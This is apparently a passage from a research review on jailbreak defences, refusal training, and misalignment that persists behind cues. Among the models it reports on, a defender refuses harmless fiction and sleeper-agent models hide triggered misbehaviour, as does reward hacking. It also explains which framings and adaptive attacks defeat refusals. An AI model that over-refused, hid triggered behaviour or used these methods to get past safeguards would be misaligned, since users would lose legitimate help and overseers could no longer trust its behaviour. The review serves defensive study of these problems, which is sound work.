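If an attacker adds up to $d$ tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request. The system therefore catches the attack at least as often as the filter catches the original request. Unlike SmoothLLM's theorem, this guarantee does not require the attack to be fragile.

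Checking many versions of a prompt causes more false refusals, as stacking safeguards does. If the filter wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts, independently each time, checking 21 versions would block 19% of harmless prompts. The versions overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but accuracy on safe prompts did fall as $d$ rose. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) also found that erase-and-check was the strongest of the defences it compared but made the model much less helpful.

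Another approach is to delete tokens at random and vote. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) keeps a random sample of the tokens that carry the meaning of a prompt and certifies the verdict against a certain number of token edits. The basic logic is that an edited token can affect only the copies that contain it. If a prompt has $n$ such tokens, each copy keeps $m$ of them and the attacker replaces $r$, the share of copies without any replaced token is

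$$\binom{n-r}{m} \Big/ \binom{n}{m}.$$

If an attacker replaces three tokens in a 100-token prompt, 73% of the copies that keep ten random tokens will contain none of the replacements. The attacker can then change the verdict on at most 27% of copies, so the majority vote still flags the prompt if the filter originally flagged more than 77% of them. If each copy keeps 20 tokens, the filter has to flag more than 99%, and if each keeps 50, this argument gives no guarantee. The filter therefore has to recognise a harmful request from a small fraction of its words, and the certificate still covers only three replaced tokens, while a paraphrase can replace nearly all 100.

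### Attacks in ordinary language

Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested these defences in August 2026 on 100 attacks written in fluent English, mostly taken from public sources. The attacks use methods such as role-play and hypothetical scenarios, and contain no strange strings. Four of the six open models they tested refused all 100 attacks without any defence, so nearly all the successes came from the other two, Microsoft's Phi-4 and IBM's Granite 4.1. Attack success is in per cent:

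| Defence | Phi-4 | Granite 4.1 | Mean of six models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 56 | 13.3 |
| SmoothLLM, 10 copies | 38 | 49 | 15.2 |
| Meaning-preserving rewrites, 7 copies | 32 | 62.5 | 16.0 |
| Masked words filled in by the model, 7 copies | 36 | 28 | 10.7 |
| Erase-and-check | 20 | 43 | 13.2 |

None of the defences gave consistent protection. For erase-and-check, the mean success rate was the same whether the system deleted 10%, 30% or 50% of the prompt. For each prompt, the filter labelled either all the shortened versions safe or all of them unsafe.

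This does not contradict the theorems, because their guarantees did not apply to these attacks. SmoothLLM's guarantee applies only to a string that stops working once enough characters change, but a role-play scenario keeps its meaning when a few letters are swapped. Erase-and-check's guarantee applies only to a plain harmful request with something added at the end. The two methods that rewrite the prompt or fill in masked words have no certificate against jailbreaks. Pratap and colleagues point out that a model asked to fill in the missing words of a role-play prompt will tend to reconstruct the role-play.

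Most of the successful attacks are leftover failures, since Granite was already answering more than half of the attacks. Phi-4's rise from 24% to 38% under SmoothLLM might instead be a moved failure. Pratap and colleagues suggest that noise disturbs the wording the model's refusals depend on, which can turn a borderline refusal into an answer. This is plausible, given that typos alone made Llama Guard 3 miss many more harmful prompts in Bassani and Sanchez's tests.

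The evidence for this is weak, however. The rise is statistically significant on its own ($p \approx 0.03$), but it is the largest rise in 30 comparisons, and Pratap and colleagues did not correct for that. Attack success on DeepSeek-R1 also rose from 0% to 11% under erase-and-check, although a method that only blocks prompts cannot turn a refusal into an answer. This suggests that success rates vary considerably for reasons unrelated to the defence. Granite's fall from 56% to 28% with masked words is large enough to remain significant after a correction, but the same method raised Phi-4's rate by 12 points.

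Pratap and colleagues did not adapt their attacks to the defences, so an attacker who did might have succeeded more often. They predict that, if noise weakens refusals, adding more of it should make borderline models comply more often, but they did not test this. A direct test would be to run each of the 100 prompts many times on Phi-4 without noise, with one noisy copy, and with the full vote. This would show whether the noise turns refusals into answers, and how much the vote then adds.

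## How refusal training changes the model, and where refusals break

Pratap and colleagues suggest that noisy prompts weaken refusals. Researchers have found that a refusal depends on a small part of the model's computation and largely on how the answer begins. This helps explain why refusals hold up well under ordinary rewording but can fail on many topics at once.

### What the training changes

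A language model first learns to continue text from a very large collection, and at that stage it will often continue a harmful question with an answer. Refusal training comes later. In its simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the developer pairs harmful requests $x$ with written refusals $y$ and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_t \log P_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

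which makes each token $y_t$ of the refusal more likely, given the request and the tokens before it. In preference optimisation, the model instead learns from pairs of answers, one marked as better. In reinforcement learning it writes its own answers, and a scoring program rewards the good ones.

None of these methods is designed to erase what the model knows about toxins or hacking. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (Shahani and Scheutz, 2025) reviews earlier findings on how little the training changes. Jain and colleagues (2024) found that it creates small, localised patterns that separate safe from unsafe requests and leaves most of the model's earlier learning untouched. Lee and colleagues (2024) found that one common kind of preference optimisation largely hides toxic behaviour instead of removing it. Refusals are also easy to lose by accident.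 Qi and colleagues (2024) found that further training on harmless tasks made models 15% to 30% less safe.

When a refusal fails, the model answers using abilities it had before refusal training. How harmful the answer is depends mainly on what the model has learned.

### One signal for many requests

As a model reads a prompt, it represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. A direction is a fixed pattern of change across that list. The central result, described in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry* (Lan, Li and colleagues, 2026), is Arditi and colleagues' (2024) finding that a single direction could induce or suppress refusals in several models. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) later argued that refusal can involve several directions or a structured region, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) argued that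 models may represent a request's harmfulness separately from the decision to refuse it. A model could therefore represent a request as harmful and still answer it.

A deliberately simple model shows what follows if refusals depend on one direction. Let $h(x)$ be the activations for request $x$ and $w$ the direction, and suppose that the model refuses whenever

$$s(x) = w \cdot h(x) > \tau.$$

Suppose 100 harmful requests on different topics score between 2 and 4 points above the threshold $\tau$. If typos and paraphrases lower the score by at most one point, the model still refuses every version. It can also refuse requests on topics missing from its training, as long as they produce the same signal. But if some unusual framing lowers every score by five points, the model answers all 100 requests, which makes that framing a universal jailbreak. If each topic had its own mechanism, a framing's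 success on one topic would be much weaker evidence that it would work on the others.

Sharing a mechanism makes failures more correlated, but not necessarily more common. Without refusal training, the model might have answered all 100 requests in any wording, so an attacker who finds the framing is no better off than before the training. The shared mechanism is worse only when compared with several independent ones.

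Different kinds of training can also leave different weaknesses. A 2026 report on an online forum compared three training objectives on the same data in three open models of 8 to 9 billion weights. Llama and Gemma models trained by plain imitation of good answers were especially vulnerable to role-play and similar framings, while versions trained with written reasoning or on preferences resisted them better. Qwen models resisted these framings under all three objectives but were vulnerable to encoded text. The report attributes the differences to which internal components are responsible for refusals, but it contradicts itself about which components those are in Qwen. It used only 60 prompts per type of attack, so the pattern of weaknesses is only suggestive, and the explanation is less certain than the pattern.

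### The first words of the answer

Refusals are also concentrated in time. Markasserithodi, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *CHASE*, cite a finding by Qi and colleagues (2025) that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of the answer. A model assigns a whole answer the probability

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x)\, P(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\, P(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

If training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, the model becomes very likely to begin with a refusal, and the rest of the refusal follows. But the training barely changes what the model writes once it has begun to comply.

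Let $c$ be the chance that the model starts to comply with a harmful request, and $r$ the chance that it then stops itself. The chance of a complete harmful answer is $c(1-r)$. With $c = 1\%$ and $r = 5\%$, this is just under 1%, so the model looks safe in an ordinary test. If an unusual prompt raises $c$ to 50%, the chance of a complete harmful answer rises to 47.5%. For a second model with the same $c$ but $r = 90\%$, it would be only 5% on the same prompt. Ordinary tests barely distinguish the two models, because both nearly always refuse from the first word.

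If the model would have given the same answer to the unusual prompt before refusal training, the failure was hidden, and it reappears when something gets the model past its opening words.

### Random noise inside the model

Shahani and Scheutz tested how stable refusals are without designing any attack. While open models responded to harmful prompts, they added random noise to the activations at every layer $l$:

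$$A'_l = A_l + \epsilon_l, \qquad \epsilon_l \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

For each model they chose a range of $\sigma$ that changed its behaviour while its output stayed readable. They ran 12 trials at each noise level, and a guard model, Llama Guard 2, judged the answers. The table gives the share it labelled unsafe, in per cent, without noise and at the noise level with the highest average:

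| Model | No noise | Highest average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 5 | 31 |
| Gemma 7B | 6 | 26 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2 | 16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2 | 32 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 | 31 |
| Qwen2 7B | 12 | 26 |
| Yi 1.5 6B | 30 | 35 |

The paper's abstract gives the largest increase as 27%, but in its detailed results unsafe answers rose by about 30 percentage points in both Llama models. The increases are far too large to be chance variation in the noise. However, the 12 trials differed only in their random noise and used the same kind of plainly harmful prompts, so they are little evidence of how the result would vary with other prompts. Llama Guard 2 might also misclassify garbled text as harmful. Shahani and Scheutz checked outputs by hand for this, but judging errors could still account for small differences such as Yi's.

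The failures set in abruptly. In Llama 3.1, unsafe answers rose from 1.8% at $\sigma = 0.0070$ to 31.3% at $\sigma = 0.0095$. If the noise simply added to the refusal score in the one-direction model, the chance of crossing the threshold would follow the normal curve that Ford and colleagues used for images, and unsafe answers would rise to only about 6%. Noise enters at every layer and again with every new token, so its effects probably build up.

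Users of a chatbot cannot add this noise, because it requires control of the computation inside the model. The experiment does not measure how often refusals fail in ordinary use. It also does not show that refusal training made harmful answers more likely under noise. To show that, Shahani and Scheutz would have had to add the same noise to copies without refusal training and find that those copies gave fewer harmful answers. It seems more likely that noise disrupts the refusal and exposes behaviour that was already there.

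Shahani and Scheutz also conclude that deeper safety training gives no extra protection, but they tested this on mathematics. They trained copies of Gemma 2B on school word problems, varying the training time and the number of unique examples. More training gave better results at first, but under strong noise all the copies performed about equally well. Refusals may behave the same way, since fine-tuning for mathematics and for refusals both make small changes to the same sort of network, but the experiment did not vary the amount of refusal training. They propose adding noise during safety training as future work, so their results do not show whether it would help.

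Qwen2.5 was the exception. As the noise increased, it went from readable refusals to incoherent or empty output without giving harmful answers in between. Shahani and Scheutz suggest that reinforcement learning with a reward that included harmlessness embedded refusal more deeply. But Qwen2.5 also had more than twice as much pretraining data as Qwen2 and a different architecture, so comparing the two models cannot isolate the cause.

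They also propose basing safety on reasoning, because a reasoning model kept the overall structure of its solutions to competition mathematics problems under noise. But its accuracy fell from 4 of 15 problems without noise to an average of 0.8 with $\sigma = 0.008$. At that noise level, Llama 3.1, a model of the same size and family, still gave unsafe answers to only about 9% of harmful prompts. A safety check that depends on reaching the right conclusion might therefore fail at least as early as an ordinary refusal.

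### R2D2 and ReFAT

A developer can also train the model against attacks, as in the min-max training of image classifiers. R2D2 (Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense) keeps a pool of harmful test cases with attack strings attached. During training, the GCG search program repeatedly updates some of the strings against the current model, so the attacks change as the model improves. The model is trained on three losses at once, which push it away from harmful answers, towards refusals, and towards good answers in ordinary conversations.

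Lan and colleagues followed one 7-billion-weight model, Mistral-7B, through 500 steps of R2D2 and compared it with a copy that had only ordinary supervised fine-tuning on conversations. To make the steps comparable, they prepared GCG attacks once and replayed the same ones at every step. They measured false refusals on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. All figures are in per cent:

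| Training step | Attack success, R2D2 | Attack success, ordinary | False refusals, R2D2 | False refusals, ordinary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting reference | 0 | 64.0 | 100 | 28.4 |
| 50 | 0 | 50.5 | 100 | 6.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 57.0 | 100 | 8.0 |
| 250 | 3.5 | 58.8 | 66.4 | 7.6 |
| 500 | 25.0 | 57.8 | 22.8 | 7.6 |

The reference is the first point at which each model refused reliably, which was step 30 for R2D2 and step 5 for the ordinary copy. The perfect scores up to step 100 mean little, since the model also refused every safe prompt. Three people rated its answers to 60 everyday requests. They found none of the answers at least partly helpful at step 50. At step 500, they found 87% at least partly helpful but only 25% clearly helpful. A quarter of the replayed attacks worked by that step.

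When Lan and colleagues generated fresh GCG attacks against each version, the success rate rose to 41.5% at step 250 and 61.3% at step 500. A developer who only replayed old attacks would have measured 3.5% at step 250. Lan and colleagues did not run fresh attacks against the ordinary copy, so it is unclear how much of R2D2's advantage would remain if both models were attacked with equal effort.

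The training does not seem to have created the weakness that the successful attacks at step 500 exploited, because 58% of those replayed on the ordinary copy also worked. R2D2 seems to have suppressed nearly all answers at first, and some harmful answers later returned along with the helpful ones.

Lan and colleagues also tracked the direction that best controlled refusal, counting only directions whose removal left the model's behaviour on safe prompts largely unchanged. Up to step 100 this direction was in a late layer of the R2D2 model, and afterwards it was in an early layer. The effective number of dimensions stayed near 1.24, where 1 would mean a single direction, so the more robust model had not spread refusal over more directions. The directions drifted further in the ordinary copy, which was much less robust, so robustness did not come simply from changing them a lot.

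In late versions of the R2D2 model, Lan and colleagues could restore refusals by acting on this small set of directions, but doing so also increased false refusals and made answers to harmless requests less useful. In the one-direction model, raising every score makes the system refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. A better safeguard would have to separate the scores of harmful requests from those of harmless ones. These results come from a single run of each method on a single model.

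ReFAT, a method by Yu and colleagues (2025), uses the shared mechanism. As Lan and colleagues describe it, the method disables the model's refusal feature during training to simulate an attack. If many attacks work by weakening that feature, the developer can prepare the model for all of them without searching for each one. How far the protection extends should depend on how many attacks work that way, since the training would not cover an attack that works differently.

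### Robustness that carried over to other attacks

The best evidence that training can remove failures instead of moving them comes from Markasserithodi and colleagues' method, CHASE. They trained one language model to attack and another to defend. The attacker received harmful requests but no examples of known jailbreaks. It earned a reward only if the defender's answer was harmful and still matched the original request, so it could not succeed by making the request harmless.

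The defender, Llama 3.1 8B, then trained on about 800 plain harmful requests and about 800 of the attacker's successful rewrites, in two stages. In the first, it wrote six answers to each prompt and received the reward

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if it complied} \\ 0.55 + 0.45\,Q & \text{if it refused,} \end{cases}$$

where $Q$, between 0 and 1, measures how well the refusal explains itself and points to something constructive. Training favours answers that score above the average of their group. If the model complies in all six, every answer scores zero and it learns nothing from that prompt. After this stage, it refused 48% of the rewrites, compared with none before.

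In the second stage, Markasserithodi and colleagues used the half-trained model's occasional refusals to train it to refuse consistently. They drew many answers from the model, picked out the best refusals, and fine-tuned it on those, together with refusals of plain harmful requests and helpful answers to harmless ones.

They tested the defender on five kinds of attack that neither model had seen in training. To check whether the source of the attacks mattered, they trained a second defender in the same way on successful PAIR attacks. The scores below measure harm on a scale from 0 to 1, where a refusal counts as 0 and specific, convincing harmful answers count most. Each is the average of two sets of 100 harmful prompts:

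| Attack | Untrained defender | Trained on PAIR | Trained with CHASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| TAP (a branching search through rewrites) | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| AutoDAN | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| PAP (persuasion techniques) | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Translation into less common languages | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| All five | 0.48 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

CHASE, which trains on the attacker's own discoveries, reduced harm by 43% across all five attacks, compared with 29% for training on PAIR, a single known attack. These figures understate the difference, because training on PAIR mostly helped against PAIR itself. On the other four attacks, training on PAIR reduced harm by only 9%, while CHASE reduced it by 51% and helped even against methods the model had never seen.

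Markasserithodi and colleagues think that the attacker rediscovered a few basic framings, such as fiction and hypothetical scenarios, that many known attacks share. This fits the results, but the two training sets could also differ in variety or difficulty. A training set that mixed several known attacks would have been a closer comparison.

CHASE training did not reduce the average harm from translated requests, which was already low. Among the other four attacks, it helped least against PAIR, which rewrites a request in response to the defender's refusals. On one of the two sets, the defender refused 11% of PAIR's attacks both before and after training, though its answers became less harmful. The trained defender never failed against the same benchmark's ready-made PAIR attacks, which were prepared against other models. As with R2D2, attacks that adapted to the model caused failures that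 fixed attacks did not.

Repeating the cycle lowered the average harm score on the five attacks to 0.16 in the second round and 0.12 in the third. Over the three rounds, the trained attacker got past the defender's refusals more often, in 51%, 62% and then 76% of attempts. But the harm score of those attacks fell from 0.47 to 0.24 and then 0.22, because the answers became vaguer and less convincing. The remaining failures in this case became more common but milder, whereas robustness training might be expected to leave rare, severe ones.

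All of these results come from one 8-billion-parameter model, with language models as judges. The model that judged whether an answer matched the request agreed fairly well with three of the researchers on 100 examples (correlation 0.84).

### Fiction and translation

CHASE had a clear cost on harmless requests. After the first round, the defender answered only 44% of XSTest's 250 safe prompts, and its refusals followed a pattern:

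| Kind of safe prompt | Answered |
|---|---|
| Privacy of public figures | 96% |
| Definitions | 76% |
| Historical events | 68% |
| Figurative language | 24% |
| Privacy of fictional characters | 16% |
| Games and fiction | 8% |

The defender had apparently learned to treat a fictional or playful setting as a sign of danger. This is excessive invariance, because the model refuses both harmful and harmless requests that share a framing. Bassani and Sanchez found the same problem in the Granite guards, which flagged most harmless requests placed in a role-play story.

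Markasserithodi and colleagues justify the defender's refusal of most harmless fiction by arguing that attackers rely heavily on fiction. They cite a 2023 study by Liu and colleagues in which 98% of jailbreaks found in use involved some kind of pretence. But a set of handwritten role-play jailbreaks, a familiar type of attack, still succeeded 27.8% of the time against the defender.

They also report no false refusals on 100 ordinary requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. The harmless examples in the second stage of training came from the same collection, so this test was easier than XSTest. On MT-Bench, which grades conversations out of ten, the model's score fell from 7.42 to 5.50, mostly because its answers in mathematics, science and the humanities got worse.

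The training examples that helped the model resist disguised attacks probably also caused these false refusals, by teaching it to treat harmless fiction as suspect. The size of the effect is uncertain because Markasserithodi and colleagues compare the results on fictional characters with GPT-4's, not with those of the same model before training.

Translated requests are the only ones for which CHASE may have made harmful answers more likely. On one set of prompts, refusals of requests translated into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong or Guarani fell from 92% to 77%, and the harm score rose from 0.04 to 0.12. Markasserithodi and colleagues attribute this to a slight weakening of the model's safety across languages during training. The defender trained on PAIR showed a similar rise in harm, so the cause may be the training procedure the two share rather than CHASE's attacks. But on the other set, refusals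 of translated requests rose from 54% to 69%, so the average refusal rate across both sets was 73% before and after training.

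## Bad behaviour that survives behind a cue

Refusal training can change the first words of an answer while leaving harmful abilities intact. Other corrective training can leave bad behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a cue, such as a particular topic or format. The clearest evidence comes from models that researchers deliberately made worse and then tried to repair.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks in which every answer contained insecure code, with no warning to the user. The model then also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. It praised Nazis, lied and gave dangerous medical advice.

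The usual test for this behaviour consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 on agreement with human values and on coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on agreement and above 50 on coherence.

### Benign data during and after the bad training

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested three remedies for misalignment: mixing benign examples into the bad training data, training on benign examples afterwards, and adding training prompts that make the bad behaviour seem acceptable or expected. All three brought misalignment on ordinary questions close to zero in most tests. But misaligned answers returned when the question resembled the bad training data, a pattern the researchers call conditional misalignment.

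In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on sets of recipes, of which 10%, 20% or 30% were poisoned. Every fish or seafood recipe contained a poisonous ingredient, and all the others were safe. The researchers then asked the models the eight questions 100 times each, in the ordinary form and in a sea-themed form.

With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. When the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The rate was 4.3% for questions about making quick money in the maritime industry and 1.4% for questions about choosing guests for a seafood dinner. These figures exclude answers that were recipes, so the misalignment extended beyond recipes. GPT-4.1's misalignment was less confined to questions containing the cue, and it gave misaligned answers to several ordinary questions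 even with 10% poisoned recipes.

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on Betley and colleagues' insecure code mixed with ordinary requests for help and good answers from GPT-4.1. At every mix up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, and GPT-4.1 did so about 2% of the time or less. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) asked for answers in a code-like format, the rates rose to 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1 with 20% insecure code in the mix. With 90%, they were 25.0% and 43.3%.

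For GPT-4o, cutting the share of insecure code from 90% to 20% therefore made little difference when the cue was present. The same pattern appeared in a third model, DeepSeek-V3.1, with both insecure code and bad security advice. For the bad advice, the cue was just a request to explain things to a beginner.

Training on benign examples afterwards worked much better. Dubiński and colleagues took models already trained on insecure code and trained them on up to 10,000 benign examples. GPT-4o then gave almost no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. With the code-like format, the rate was about ten times higher, at 0.41%, while the original GPT-4o gave none. That rate is only about ten answers in 2,400 (eight questions, 100 answers to each, three trained copies). Some misalignment also survived in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1.

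Dubiński and colleagues explain these results by separating a general tendency to misbehave from one tied to a cue. As a simplified formula, let the log-odds of a misaligned answer to prompt $x$ be

$$z(x) = u + c\,k(x),$$

where $u$ is the general tendency, $k(x)$ is 1 if the prompt contains the cue and 0 if it does not, and $c$ is the extra tendency when the cue is present. Every bad example contains the cue, so the bad data push up $u + c$. The benign examples lack it, so they push down only $u$. A model that trains on both at once can fit all the data with a low $u$ and a high $c$, and more benign data will not change that. If the benign training comes afterwards, no bad examples hold $u + c$ up any longer, so lowering $u$ also lowers the rate with the cue. This fits the difference between 22.3% and 0.41%.

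### Prompts that excuse the bad examples

The third remedy is inoculation prompting. During training, the developer adds a prompt that asks for the bad behaviour or explains it, then removes the prompt before release. If the user has asked for insecure code, an insecure answer is not a sign of a malicious assistant, so training on it is less likely to make the model malicious in general.

Dubiński and colleagues trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described the assistant as evil. Misaligned answers later returned under system prompts that only told the model to be honest or to seek the truth. The same prompts had no such effect on the original GPT-4.1 or on copies trained on secure code.

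The model's internal state may explain why such harmless prompts work as cues. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models on five kinds of bad advice with the same "evil assistant" prompt. The 7-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% with the training prompt.

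They then tried many other system prompts and measured how similar the model's activations just before it began to answer were to its activations on the training examples. This similarity predicted how often a prompt brought back misaligned answers (rank correlation 0.89) better than similarity in wording and meaning did (0.67). The results are correlational, and to use the method a developer must know which training examples to compare against.

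A remedy applied earlier in training has the same weakness. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) taught a model that unsafe behaviour belongs to a context marked by a new token, then trained it on risky advice in that context. On tests unrelated to the advice, misalignment without the token fell from 41% to 17%. But prompts that resembled the training prompts raised misalignment again, even without the token. Ordinary inoculation prompting also worked at least as well as this method.

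### Training on the model's own answers

Most of the bad examples in these experiments came from a different model. In on-policy training, a model learns from answers it wrote itself, as it does in most reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues compared the two on wrong answers to trivia questions and on two datasets whose prompts requested bad material for teaching. The table shows misaligned answers with the cue present, in per cent:

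| Model and bad examples | Another model's answers | The model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, wrong trivia answers | 21.6 | 11.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, wrong trivia answers | 18.4 | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, wrong trivia answers | 16.1 | 15.1 |
| GPT-4.1, insecure code for teaching | 8.0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1, bad security advice for teaching | 11.6 | 0 |

On-policy training helped GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1 but made almost no difference to Qwen3-32B in this comparison. Qwen's rate did fall from 11.5% to 2.3% with a stricter filter on the trivia answers. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the benefit depends on how much the other answers differ from the model's own writing.

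They also tested training data that included written reasoning before each answer. DeepSeek-V3.1's rate with the cue fell from 18.4% to 3.1%. They attribute this drop to the reasoning explaining why the answer is wrong. However, the rate fell to 6.3% when they trained on the same answers without the reasoning, so most of the improvement had another cause. One possible cause is answer length, since the answers behind the 18.4% figure had at most eight words and the newer ones had at least 20. Reasoning did not help Qwen3-32B, whose rate was 17.0%.

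### Hidden or moved

These are hidden failures if the model would have behaved at least as badly under the cue without the remedy. Dubiński and colleagues provide that comparison for GPT-4.1 in three settings. In the first two, they trained on another model's answers and measured misaligned answers to the eight questions. In the third, 90 training examples matched details of Hitler's life, among about 3,000 benign ones, and they measured how often the model gave its name as Hitler. All figures are in per cent:

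| Training data | No remedy, no cue | No remedy, cue | Remedy, no cue | Remedy, cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code, reframed as teaching material | 57.7 | 64.1 | 0.2 | 8.0 |
| Bad security advice, reframed as teaching material | 56.3 | 67.8 | 0 | 11.6 |
| Hitler persona, with a prompt about role-play | 31 | 0 | near 0 | near 100 |

The remedy greatly reduced misalignment in the first two settings even with the cue present, but the misalignment that remained did not show up in tests without the cue. This supports Dubiński and colleagues' view that the remedies are still worth using, as long as developers do not take a clean result on ordinary tests as proof that the misalignment is gone.

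The Hitler persona is an exception, and fits the pattern of a moved failure. Without the remedy, the role-play prompt stopped the model from claiming to be Hitler. After training with that prompt, the model almost always made the claim when the prompt was present and almost never without it. (The near-zero figure leaves out one of ten trained copies, in which the remedy failed.)

The effect on broader misbehaviour was much smaller. Misaligned answers to the eight questions fell from 11% to 6% without a system prompt, and the rate was 13% with the role-play prompt. Models without the remedy gave misaligned answers 3% to 19% of the time, depending on the system prompt, so 13% is not clearly worse.

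Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, report another remedy that backfired. They wanted to protect a model from the effects of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward by exploiting flaws in how a task is scored. Before reinforcement learning, they trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model expressed this view even when challenged, so the training appeared to have worked.

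After learning to hack, however, the model that had read the documents scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment across repeated runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had not read them. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's association between hacking and misbehaviour.

### Safe in chat, unsafe as an agent

The case closest to commercial practice is a 2025 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, which Dubiński and colleagues describe. Models learned reward hacking in a realistic reinforcement learning set-up and became misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misaligned behaviour from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in tests on multi-step agentic tasks.

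The cue here is a whole kind of task, agentic work, which people commonly use these models for. The safety training may not have carried over to it from conversations. This failure is easier to find than one triggered by an obscure phrase, because a developer can test the model on the tasks it will perform.

In an experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues, inoculation prompting reduced misalignment by 75% to 90%. The model learned from its own answers and wrote out its reasoning, which may be part of why inoculation worked so well. Jose and Stastny confirmed in their own set-up that inoculated models were about as well behaved as models that had never learned to hack, but they cite a replication by Golechha and colleagues (2026) that found no measurable benefit.

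### Triggers planted on purpose

Researchers had already studied such cues planted as deliberate sabotage. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. The triggered behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback and adversarial training, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025).

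In some cases, adversarial training taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they looked safer in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. In terms of the formula above, the training narrowed the set of prompts for which $k(x) = 1$ and left $c$ high. This is direct evidence that robustness training can hide a failure, although Hubinger and colleagues had deliberately trained the failure into the models.

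Planted triggers do not always survive renewed safety training. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments by Cao and colleagues with triggers that switch off refusals in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. Short triggers became nearly useless after one round of this training, while longer ones still worked after several.

A trigger planted in pretraining can also survive later training. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), the trigger was an ordinary piece of text in a 4-billion-parameter model. The attack's success rate over 32 tries was 92.0% after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference optimisation and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With a rare string as the trigger, the rate was only 10% to 14%. Without a trigger, the bad output appeared in at most 0.06% of samples. The later training used clean data but did not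 target the trigger.

A developer who knows the cue can train against it. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) took three inoculated models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and trained each to answer with the training prompt as it had answered without the prompt. Misaligned answers under the prompt fell to nearly zero, and paraphrased and indirect versions of the cue also lost most of their effect. Each test used only eight questions with five answers each, too few to rule out a misalignment rate of a few per cent.

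Like training a filter on groups of paraphrases, this helps only if the behaviour it copies is already good.

### How far this applies to refusals

The artificial data probably make the effect look cleaner than it would be in a commercial model. Each set of bad examples had a uniform subject or format, which made the cue easy for the model to learn and for the researchers to guess. Dubiński and colleagues still found the effect when only 5% of the training examples were insecure code, but a careful developer would probably notice that much contamination. They argue that real training data also come in batches with their own formats, so bad examples could still become tied to a cue. The developer would then not know which cue to test.

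Emergent misalignment may also be sensitive to details of the data unrelated to harm. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, alternately trained a Qwen2.5 model on risky and safe financial advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it then resisted further training on risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After the researchers matched the lengths, training on risky advice could make the repaired model misaligned again.

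Their results also give a reason not to apply these findings directly to refusals. They tested the misaligned model on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and saw no strong effect. The model gave harmful answers to harmless questions, but its responses to harmful questions stayed largely the same. Most of the experiments on conditional misalignment also use harmless questions, and the scoring counts a sexist remark as misaligned just as it does dangerous advice. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about how often a cue would make a model help with a weapon.

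A model's refusals can depend on a cue if training rewards that. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, rewarded OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests written in a particular style, and penalised it for answering the same requests in plain form. After 60 training steps, the model gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in that style, up from 8%. The rate for plain requests barely changed, so a test using only plain requests would have missed the increase.

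Models first trained on a written set of principles, including a rule against helping with serious harm, learned the behaviour more slowly but reached about the same rate after 120 steps. Restating the principles to them did not restore their refusals.

The model had previously refused most of these requests, so the failure was new, but it came from rewarding harmful answers, not from robustness training. A developer could accidentally cause a similar failure if an automatic grader detected harmful answers in most styles but rewarded them as helpful in one.

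## Blocking more attacks without refusing more harmless requests

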